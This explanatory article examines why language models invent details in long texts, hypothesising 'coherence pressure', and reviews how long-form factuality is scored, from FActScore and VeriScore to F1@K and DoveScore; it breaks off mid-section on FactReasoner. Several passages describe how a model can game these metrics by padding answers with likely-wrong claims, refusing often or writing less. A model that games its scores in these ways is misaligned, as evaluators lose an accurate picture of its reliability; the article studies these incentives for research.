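# Narrative coherence and fabricated detail in long texts written by language models

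## How could the need for coherence make a model invent details?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far. When people ask chatbots for biographies, company histories or summaries of medical research, the answers often mix true statements with invented ones. One of several explanations researchers have offered is that a long story or argument needs causes, motives, transitions and supporting evidence, and a model that lacks them may make them up. Coherence pressure is a name for this hypothesised tendency to produce whatever makes a text consistent, connected and complete, whether or not it is true. The direct evidence for it is thin, and some of it is only correlational.

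### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Charles", for example, nearly all the probability falls on "Darwin". A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. Every token depends on the ones before it, and the loop has no step for deleting earlier tokens.

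The probabilities come first of all from pretraining. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(next token | text so far)

P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave it 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; if the model gave it 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The sum therefore falls when the model moves probability towards whatever writers usually put in that kind of place. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) point out in *From Architecture to Output* that every term rewards agreement with the training text and none refers to truth. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model sees only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false.

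A likely statement is often true, because most people who name the author of *The Origin of Species* name the right man. Likely statements are less dependably true where the training text has little on a subject. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that training on error-free text still produces errors. Birthdays, their example, follow no pattern, so a model can learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, which minimising the sum tends to bring about.

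The birthday result concerns single facts, and it would hold even for a model that wrote only lists. The idea of coherence pressure adds a claim about which gaps a text creates for the model to fill.

### Hallucinations, confabulations and two kinds of claim

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish errors of factuality, where an answer conflicts with the real world, from errors of faithfulness, where it departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. In one of their examples, a user asks about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers that the construction wiped out the "Parisian tiger" and set off the global green architecture movement. The tiger never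 existed, and the movement, though real, has many origins.

An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information, separated from a longer text so that someone can check it, such as "The Parisian tiger was a species." A connecting claim relates two facts by cause, motive, time order, comparison or evidential support. For example, "The Eiffel Tower set off the green architecture movement" misleads even though the tower and the movement both exist.

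Confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap with something plausible. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) instead define it as "a narrative impulse to schematize the information at hand into self-consistent stories". On their definition, the impulse produces fictional details when there is too little information to complete the story. They also think the impulse may be valuable, since people use stories to make sense of things. Their paper is an early statement of the idea that hallucination and storytelling are related.

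### What "coherence" demands

*CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark for judging generated texts, uses the linguist Tanya Reinhart's three conditions for coherence: sentences must connect formally, agree logically with what precedes them, and be relevant to the topic and the situation. A slightly different division, into consistency, connection and completeness, is more useful for explaining invented details.

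Consistency means agreement with what the text has already said, and it affects the probabilities that models assign to tokens. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested models on pairs of short stories in which the same sentence either fitted the story before it or clashed with it. Every model gave the sentence a lower probability where it clashed. If the earlier text contains a falsehood, consistency therefore favours sentences that agree with that falsehood, though it does not create falsehoods by itself.

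Readers of prose expect facts to be connected, with one thing leading to another or a piece of evidence supporting a conclusion. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, found that models readily infer cause from order. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on synthetic sentences about numbered events, such as one event preceding another, and then compared the probabilities it gave to different causal statements. When the training sentences always mentioned the cause first, the model picked the right causal statement in 93% of cases if the test sentence kept that order and in 2% if it reversed it. When they mixed up the order of mention, the model instead treated the earlier event as the cause of the later one. The experiment tested older models choosing between fixed statements, so it does not show how often a current model makes the same mistake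 in an essay.

Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, used a task closer to free writing. One prompt asked models to fuse the periodic table with tarot divination into a scientific method of prediction. Another asked for the similarities and differences between the two subjects. A separate model rated the answers from 0 (factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation), and answers to the fusion prompt scored clearly higher. Answers to a prompt that combined mathematical tilings with traditional crafts, which are related subjects, scored lowest. So combining two subjects did not raise the score when they had a real link. But the comparison rests on a single pair of prompts, and the rating scale counted "unwarranted concept connections", which the tarot prompt more or less requested.

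Completeness means filling every slot that the genre or the requested length calls for. A biography is expected to cover childhood, schooling and motives, whether or not anyone recorded them. The cleanest experiment on this demand, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), used forms. It showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. It invented one in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public mood, and in none when the form offered "insufficient evidence" as a choice.

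A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, a multiple-choice field, in all 20 trials. It never invented a quote, because that field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

The input and the question stayed the same, so missing information alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%. Not every model showed such a jump. Most of the smaller models already invented reactions in nearly every prose answer, so the form could hardly raise their rates, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields every time. A form with no honest option also puts much more pressure on a model than a genre does. Usman's result shows that pressure to fill a slot can lead models to invent details, but not how much of that pressure ordinary prose exerts.

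### The engineer who left in 1991

An invented example shows how these demands could produce a false sentence. Suppose a model has learned that an engineer, Marta Lind, left a firm called Halden in 1991 and founded another firm in 1993, but not why she left. A user asks for her life story. The model writes an opening that mentions the new firm, and then "Lind left Halden in 1991". The table gives made-up probabilities for what comes next in the life story and in a plain list of dates.

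| What follows "left Halden in 1991" | Life story | List of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the sentence or entry ends | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "after a quarrel with the management" | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Some other reason | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| "for reasons that are not recorded" | 0.02 | 0.005 |

In the life story, the quarrel is more than twelve times as likely as the admission. This could happen even if nothing is wrong with the training text. Biographers who know a reason usually give it, while those who don't tend to say nothing about it, so the words "not recorded" are rare. Kalai and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics, where the training text for each question contains the answer with some probability and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A model that fits such text well will admit ignorance about as rarely as the text does. Pretraining would penalize a model that swapped the two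 probabilities. Whenever a biography in the training text went on to a quarrel, the penalty for that phrase would rise from 1.4 (−log 0.25) to 3.9 (−log 0.02).

The model could also avoid inventing a reason by ending the sentence, but whether it does depends heavily on the format. The two facts are the same in both columns, but the model states a reason in 68% of life stories and 4.5% of lists. If a user asked directly why Lind left, the model would be even less likely to stop there.

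The opening of the life story can also affect which details the model adds later. If the model has already mentioned that the person started a rival firm, it may write that a quarrel came first, whether or not one took place. A quarrel is a more familiar lead-up to a rival firm in its training text than, for example, a long illness.

Some gaps are probably easier to fill than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models with questions about made-up people and things, which the models should have refused to answer. Models tended to invent an answer rather than refuse when the relation was more "linear", meaning roughly that a simple transformation of the model's internal representation of the subject yields a plausible value. The study covered 15 kinds of factual attribute, and motives may behave differently, but a reason for leaving a job may also be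 easy to invent because there are a few stock ones.

### How much coherence can explain

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute fabrication almost entirely to the need for coherence. They call transformers, the design behind most current language models, "coherence engines" that must always extend the text and have no option to decline. In their hypothetical example, a prompt states that Aristotle learned about the heavens from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may write a fluent account of the influence, even though the same model often gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. They grant that the leading models are now less likely to make this particular mistake, but argue in a later paper, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), that no change of incentives can remove the underlying cause.

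A program that can only continue a text can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other. GPT-5.5 declined in 39 of Usman's 40 prose trials. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that such refusals are only learned patterns. They may be right, but a learned refusal still keeps the false statement out of the answer.

Invention does not seem to depend on the transformer's particular mechanisms either. Sadi and colleagues compared two models trained on the same text, one of which lacked attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different parts of a text. Each answered 3 of 200 difficult factual questions correctly, and they made errors on 182 of the same questions. With scores this close to zero, the comparison could have missed a smaller effect of attention. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable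 Generation* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in many positions over several passes, also hallucinate. The researchers substantially reduced the problem by giving the model a "null" token to leave a slot empty.

The more defensible form of the hypothesis is that when texts of a given kind usually include a certain detail or connection, a model is more likely to write a plausible one than to leave it out. Further training can strengthen or weaken this tendency.

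### What the hypothesis predicts

If coherence pressure is real, four things should follow:

- Errors should be over-represented on connecting claims. Lind's dates should be right more often than the reason that joins them.
- With the model's knowledge held fixed, a prompt that demands a connection should produce more errors than one that does not.
- Errors should become rarer when the facts may stand as a list.
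- The inventions should fit the earlier text, as the quarrel fits the new firm.

Some of these predictions would provide stronger evidence than others. A model could make more errors about the motives and causes that connect events than about dates simply because motives and causes are often harder to find in the record. Invented details that fit the earlier text are weak evidence, because almost any theory of a program that writes likely continuations would predict them. The most informative experiments change how much coherence the text needs while keeping the model's knowledge the same.

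They also help to distinguish coherence pressure from three other possible explanations for invented details. In facts exhaustion, a model uses its reliable knowledge first and turns to doubtful details as the text grows. In snowballing, an early false claim leads the model to make more false claims that build on it or defend it. In rewarded guessing, training and tests give a model more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting that it doesn't know.

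These explanations can all be true at once, and most of them apply only when the model lacks the relevant information. The model in the example had no information about why Lind left. By that sentence, it may have already used everything it had about her career, and its training may have made it less likely to write "not recorded". The next paragraph may then explain what the quarrel was about.

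## How is accuracy measured in long text?

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Researchers therefore split an answer into atomic claims, check each one and combine the verdicts into a score. The choices they make at each step can change the score.

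### From text to verdicts

Suppose a model writes this about Marta Lind, the invented engineer: "Lind left Halden in 1991 after a quarrel with the management. She founded another firm two years later." *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four stages, and a formula then turns the verdicts into a score.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims: "Lind left Halden in 1991", "Lind quarrelled with the management" and "She founded another firm two years later".
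2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The last one becomes "Marta Lind founded another firm in 1993".
3. A program searches Wikipedia, the web or a collection of documents for passages that bear on each claim.
4. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. The formula combines the verdicts.

If the search turns up both dates but nothing about a quarrel, two of the three claims have support and the text scores 0.67. A bare list of the two dates would score 1. (The splitting has also dropped the link between the quarrel and the departure.)

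An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues ask whether a chosen source supports a claim, because sources can disagree about what is true. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. A method that counted only contradicted claims as errors could therefore miss invented details, especially motives. If the model made up Lind's quarrel with her managers, a search would be unlikely to contradict it, because probably nobody ever wrote down that she got on well with them.

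Splitting a text into claims takes judgment. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require an atomic claim to be indivisible, faithful to the original text, checkable and understandable without its context. They had people split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 such claims, then gave language models the same task. The best, a small model they had trained for it, scored 66 out of 100 even when a close match in meaning was enough. Today's models may well do better, but even careful people can disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins.

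### Precision and F1@K

Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and N the number of unsupported ones. Factual precision is the supported share:

precision = S / (S + N)

A model can get a high precision by writing very little. A second measure, recall, is meant to penalise that, but it needs some idea of how much the answer should have contained. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography, so evaluators choose a number K of supported claims that counts as enough:

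recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 0 if the answer has no supported claims. The table compares two hypothetical answers to the same question, with K set to 25.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall at 25 | F1@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
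| Long | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Short and safe | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The short answer has higher precision but a much lower F1@K. Which answer a reader should prefer depends on what the three unsupported claims were about.

A model trained to maximise F1@K can gain by adding a detail that is more likely wrong than right. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). Each new claim adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if it is supported. The expected score therefore rises whenever the claim's chance of support is more than half the current score, a threshold of about 38% for the long answer in the table. Once the answer has K supported claims, this incentive largely disappears, because another claim then helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's existing claims are on average.

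F1@K scores also depend on the choice of K. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of task to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Marinescu and colleagues used 32 for biographies. The long answer in the table would score 0.74 with a K of 26 and 0.65 with a K of 32, so F1@K scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same task.

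Models that write longer answers have an advantage. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, which averaged 56.0 and 43.5 out of 100. They attribute the lower score to that version's shorter answers, which were about 9 sentences long, compared with 16 for the other version.

OpenAI corrects in the opposite direction on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against checklists and so also tends to favour long ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deduction for answers above 2,000 characters and a bonus for shorter ones. This correction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 58.4 to 56.5 and raised the newer GPT-6 Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3, which put GPT-6 Astra ahead.

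Recall at K only counts supported claims, so 25 trivial claims score as well as 25 important ones. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each answer with the facts in a reference answer, so a model cannot raise its score by repeating one correct fact. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights recall by the importance of each fact.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

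Three methods from 2023 and 2024 established the practice of measuring accuracy claim by claim. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore by prompting each system with "Tell me a bio of" and the name of one of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of the atomic claims in each biography, and other freelancers checked those claims against the English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

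Min and colleagues gave every claim the same weight and left refusals out of the score. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, so its score of 58.3% covers only the ones it wrote. The researchers acknowledged that a model could raise its score by refusing often or writing less. To avoid the cost of human checkers, they also built an automatic version that estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%.

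In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, the F1@K measure, and LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. LongFact extended the testing from people to objects and concepts. SAFE checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia and adds the rewriting step, which FActScore lacked. This step is needed because a claim such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked without knowing which film it means.

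SAFE also filters out claims that it classifies as irrelevant, but Song and colleagues found that this filter removed claims that needed checking. They also criticised SAFE for splitting one statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If one supported claim in the long answer above were split into four in the same way, the answer would have 20 supported claims out of 23, and its F1@25 would rise from 0.76 to 0.83 with no new information.

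Song and colleagues' VeriScore method checks only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state in enough detail for someone to look it up. It skips advice, opinions and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". It reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Raters who compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in short stories.

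Song and colleagues then compared 16 models on six kinds of task, and the ranking changed from task to task. GPT-4o had the best average, but on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations it scored 51.5, behind the much smaller Mistral-7B at 54.8. Gemma-2B scored 60.7 on LongFact and 4.6 on biographies. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a model's general accuracy. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as both extractor and judge.

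### How reliable are the automatic judges?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper checker, BAFE, for their experiments on length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and runs one Google search, whereas SAFE runs five. To test BAFE, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies, then compared the majority verdicts with those of the three automatic methods.

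| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |

FActScore's result seems inconsistent with the error of less than 2% that Min and colleagues reported, partly because their human checkers also relied on Wikipedia, while those of Zhao and colleagues could use any source. FActScore rejects a true claim if it is missing from the one page it checks. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, does not mention who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The smaller error also applies to a model's overall score, in which true claims marked false and false claims marked true cancel out. A method can therefore be accurate enough to rank models but still be poor at identifying which sentences are false.

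Zhao and colleagues compared their own method, BAFE, with other methods only on biographies, where facts are unusually easy to look up. Even there, BAFE's results differed from human judgments on about 84 of the 786 claims. Not all of these differences were BAFE's mistakes, because people also disagree with one another.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports less agreement on a wider range of subjects. OpenAI's grading model agreed with people on 75% of claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. This is plausible, since a program can run far more searches than a person would. It also means that human verdicts are becoming a less dependable standard for testing graders.

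Researchers have started to build benchmarks for testing the checkers. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses one called FastFact-Bench, which contains 400 long answers, averaging 465 words each, from five earlier benchmarks. People annotated both the claim extraction and the verdicts, so researchers can tell whether a checker's errors come from splitting the text into claims or from judging those claims.

### Scores of recent models

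OpenAI still uses the LongFact and FActScore prompts but grades the answers with its own method. Its o3 model lists the claims in an answer and uses a browser to check them in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives the share of incorrect claims when the models answered without tools.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
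|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| o3 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 8.9% | 38.7% |

The 2.8% error rate is not directly comparable with the 41.7% implied by ChatGPT's 58.3% accuracy score from 2023. Min and colleagues counted every claim that Wikipedia did not support as an error, while OpenAI's grader could search the whole web. The models have certainly become more accurate, but some of the difference comes from the method. The table also has no measure of recall, so a model that made fewer or safer claims would look better in it. Graders and people disagree on far more than 1% of claims, so the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on the LongFact prompts means very little.

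o3 made errors in about one claim in twenty when explaining a concept and almost one in four when describing a person. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from a separate run, puts the error rate on biographies at 24.2%, and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* puts it at 5.7%. On concepts, search only reduced the rate from 5.9% to 4.5%. A biography needs a narrative with or without search, so the large drop suggests that most of o3's errors about people depended on missing knowledge. The drop does not rule out coherence pressure as a cause, because that pressure would also have most of its effect where the model lacks the facts.

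Measured hallucination rates for models of the same generation are very different on harder questions. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking had hallucination rates of about 30% even with web search, and Opus 4.5 reached about 60% without it. OpenAI had found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on prompts resembling everyday ChatGPT use, according to a report on the website Aigazine. The two tests differ in their questions and grading, so neither figure is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.2.

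*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages a model's accuracy on four tests: questions about images, questions to answer from memory, questions that need a search, and long answers that must stay within a supplied document. The document test, FACTS Grounding, has 860 prompts with up to 32,000 tokens of source text, according to *Thomson* (2026). It measures faithfulness, while the memory test measures factuality. Because the average combines the two, a model that recalls little but stays close to its documents could score the same as a model with the opposite strengths.

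OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which people had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It counted the responses with at least one error and found substantially fewer than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in everyday use, because it picked conversations that were especially likely to cause hallucinations.

### What one average hides

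The same share of false claims can produce very different shares of answers with errors. If 1% of the claims are false in 100 answers of 40 claims each, the 40 false claims could all be in one answer or spread across 40 answers, one in each. If every claim had the same independent 1% chance of being false, about a third of the answers would contain at least one error. In Aigazine's report on GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses contained a major error. A doctor or lawyer who relies on whole answers would care more about the share of responses with errors.

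An average over many subjects can also obscure large differences in accuracy between them. ChatGPT's precision in the 2023 biographies averaged 58.3%, but it was about 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure.

The average also doesn't show where in an answer the errors are, which one would need to know to find their cause. Suppose three models each write a biography of Lind with 17 supported claims out of 20. All three have a precision of 0.85 and an F1@25 of 0.76, but their errors form different patterns.

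| The three unsupported claims | Example | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The last three, unrelated to one another | Two minor prizes and a date | Facts exhaustion |
| Three in a row, each building on the one before | A quarrel, its subject and its outcome | Snowballing |
| Three reasons, scattered among correct dates | Why she changed jobs, moved and retired | Coherence pressure |

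Real errors will seldom be this easy to classify. A model might invent a quarrel to explain someone's departure and then describe it at length, which would fit both snowballing and coherence pressure.

Min and colleagues found that precision was lower in the later parts of the biographies for all three systems. They suggested that this was because biographies tend to start with widely known facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. Recording the position of each error shows the decline but doesn't separate these two causes. To do that, a checker would also have to record which claims depend on which.

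The annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant. They did so for about a tenth of ChatGPT's claims, nearly always because the claim built on an earlier one that had no support. The final score counts these claims the same as any other error.

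## Can checking claims one by one catch a false connection?

A text can mislead even when every atomic claim in it is true. The methods described so far check each claim separately and count the verdicts, so they can miss a false connection between two true facts. If coherence pressure mostly produces false connections, these methods will understate its effects.

### Two ways for a false "because" to survive

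Suppose a biography of Marta Lind contains the sentence "Lind left Halden in 1991 because the management had rejected her engine design." She did leave in 1991, and the management did reject the design, but she left to look after her father. Whether a checker detects the error depends on the judge and on the splitter, the model that divides the text into claims.

| Claims from the splitter | What the judge does | Precision |
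|---|---|---|
| The departure; the rejection | Finds support for both | 2 of 2 |
| The departure; the rejection; "Lind left because of the rejection" | Finds support for both events and approves the reason too | 3 of 3 |
| The departure; the rejection; "Lind left because of the rejection" | Looks for a passage that gives the reason and finds none | 2 of 3 |

If the splitter drops the connection, the judge can't check it. If the splitter keeps it, the judge may find one passage about the departure and another about the design, and wrongly accept them together as proof of the reason. A stricter judge would catch the error, but that would barely lower a longer text's score. In a biography with 20 claims, where only the connection is false, precision would fall from 1 to 0.95.

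Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a deliberately absurd example of two true claims joined by a false causal link: Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. They acknowledge that neither their method nor earlier ones test for such links.

Judges seem to be lenient about causes. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to sort true causal hypotheses from false ones. Most models accepted every true hypothesis, but every model also accepted at least half of the false ones, and the worst accepted 83%. The figures come from medicine and don't isolate cases where a model had good evidence for both halves of a false link.

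### How splitters differ

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested how much the splitter affects the score. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, 500 from each of 12 models, and split each one in several ways, four of which appear in the table. WiCE is a dataset for checking claims against their sources, and its prompt is an instruction for a model to segment a sentence into individual facts.

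| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that match the original sentence | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The parser extracts claims from a sentence's grammar, and a language model then rewrites them as English sentences. This process turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", a claim Wikipedia is unlikely to support. The scoring formula counts such mistakes against the model that wrote the biography. GPT-4's biographies ranked first for accuracy with every other splitter but third with the parser.

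The three prompts gave scores within about two points of each other, although one produced more than twice as many claims as another. This agreement is reassuring for anyone who wants an overall score, but it is little help in judging connections. Wanner and colleagues rate splitters by DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. A splitter can score well by cutting the sentence about Lind into many small true claims and leaving out "because". Wanner and colleagues therefore also inspected some output by hand to see what was missing.

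They recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. Doing so raised average precision with the FActScore prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%. This removes claims the splitter added, but it can't restore a connection the splitter left out.

FActScore prompts a model to split text into "independent facts", which may encourage it to drop the dependence between them. Russell's theory leaves more room for connections because an atomic fact can be a relation between individuals as well as a property of one. Wanner and colleagues count events as individuals, so "The rejection led to the departure" could be a claim of its own. They also found that the worked examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than the wording of the instruction, so a prompt meant to preserve causes probably needs examples that preserve them.

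Several newer methods try to keep more of the original meaning:

- *VeriFact* (2025) looks for incomplete and missing facts after the split. When people repaired facts by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of the repaired ones.
- *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a splitting procedure with a separate step for restoring omitted relations of time, cause and comparison.
- *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list such relations before it splits the sentence. The model must then produce the smallest possible factual units, so it could still lose a relation that it has just listed.
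- *TriQua* (2026) turns each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers where the fact needs them.
- *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with summaries of texts and tables, keeps a figure and its explanation together if the summary explicitly links them, even across two sentences. The splitter must also preserve how strongly the summary states a cause.

The *LOOMSUM* rule comes closest to handling the Lind sentence. But all of these methods are applied before the judging step, so a lenient judge could still approve the connection.

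### True facts about the wrong person

Chiang and Lee tested whether models would combine true facts into false biographies. They collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. For each name, they gave a model five short Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography of "the person".

In a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama 2 wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the biography combines two different men.

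Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks all the group's claims against only that page. Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
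| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at telling the people in them apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it deducted too little, taking 8.9 points off Llama's score where the annotators took off 16.4.

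Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, because the facts and the page titles were in the prompt. The request for one person's biography may have led the models to write a single life story. But ChatGPT received the same request and usually wrote separate biographies, so the weaker models may also have had trouble telling the people apart.

### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, changed the order of events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. If a writer puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event took place.

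The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 source texts, drawn from books and television transcripts and averaging about 4,200 words, each with a correct summary. To make each lie, GPT-4o-mini divided the correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the previous ones. The lies have four levels of difficulty, from the easiest, which reverse the order of 80–90% of all pairs of events, to the hardest, which reverse 5–15%. In a sample of 200 lies, people judged that at least 96% at every level changed the meaning and at least 98% left the events themselves intact.

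Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by the chance that it rated a correct summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
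| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

GPT-4o-mini did about 14 points better when it read the whole summary than when it judged atomic claims for FActScore. Newer models would probably do better on whole summaries, but they should not do much better when judging claims for FActScore, because even a perfect judge of separate claims would give both summaries full marks.

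DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

DoveScore is αEO + (1 − α)D, where E and D are the supported shares of events and descriptions, α is the share of all claims that are events, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but half the event pairs are reversed, DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while FActScore is 1.

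DoveScore would still give full marks to the sentence about Lind, because the management did reject her design before she left. It checks only time order, and a connecting claim can involve other relations. Even on time order, DoveScore was barely better than GPT-4o-mini given the whole summary. Zheng and colleagues also caution that language models wrote the lies, which may not resemble the false stories that people write.

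### FactReasoner's probabilities

Marinescu and colleagues' FactReasoner uses all the evidence together to calculate the probability that each claim is true. It represents every claim and retrieved passage as a variable that can be true or false. A claim starts at a probability of 0.5 and a passage at, for example, 0.99. A language model estimates whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and how strongly.

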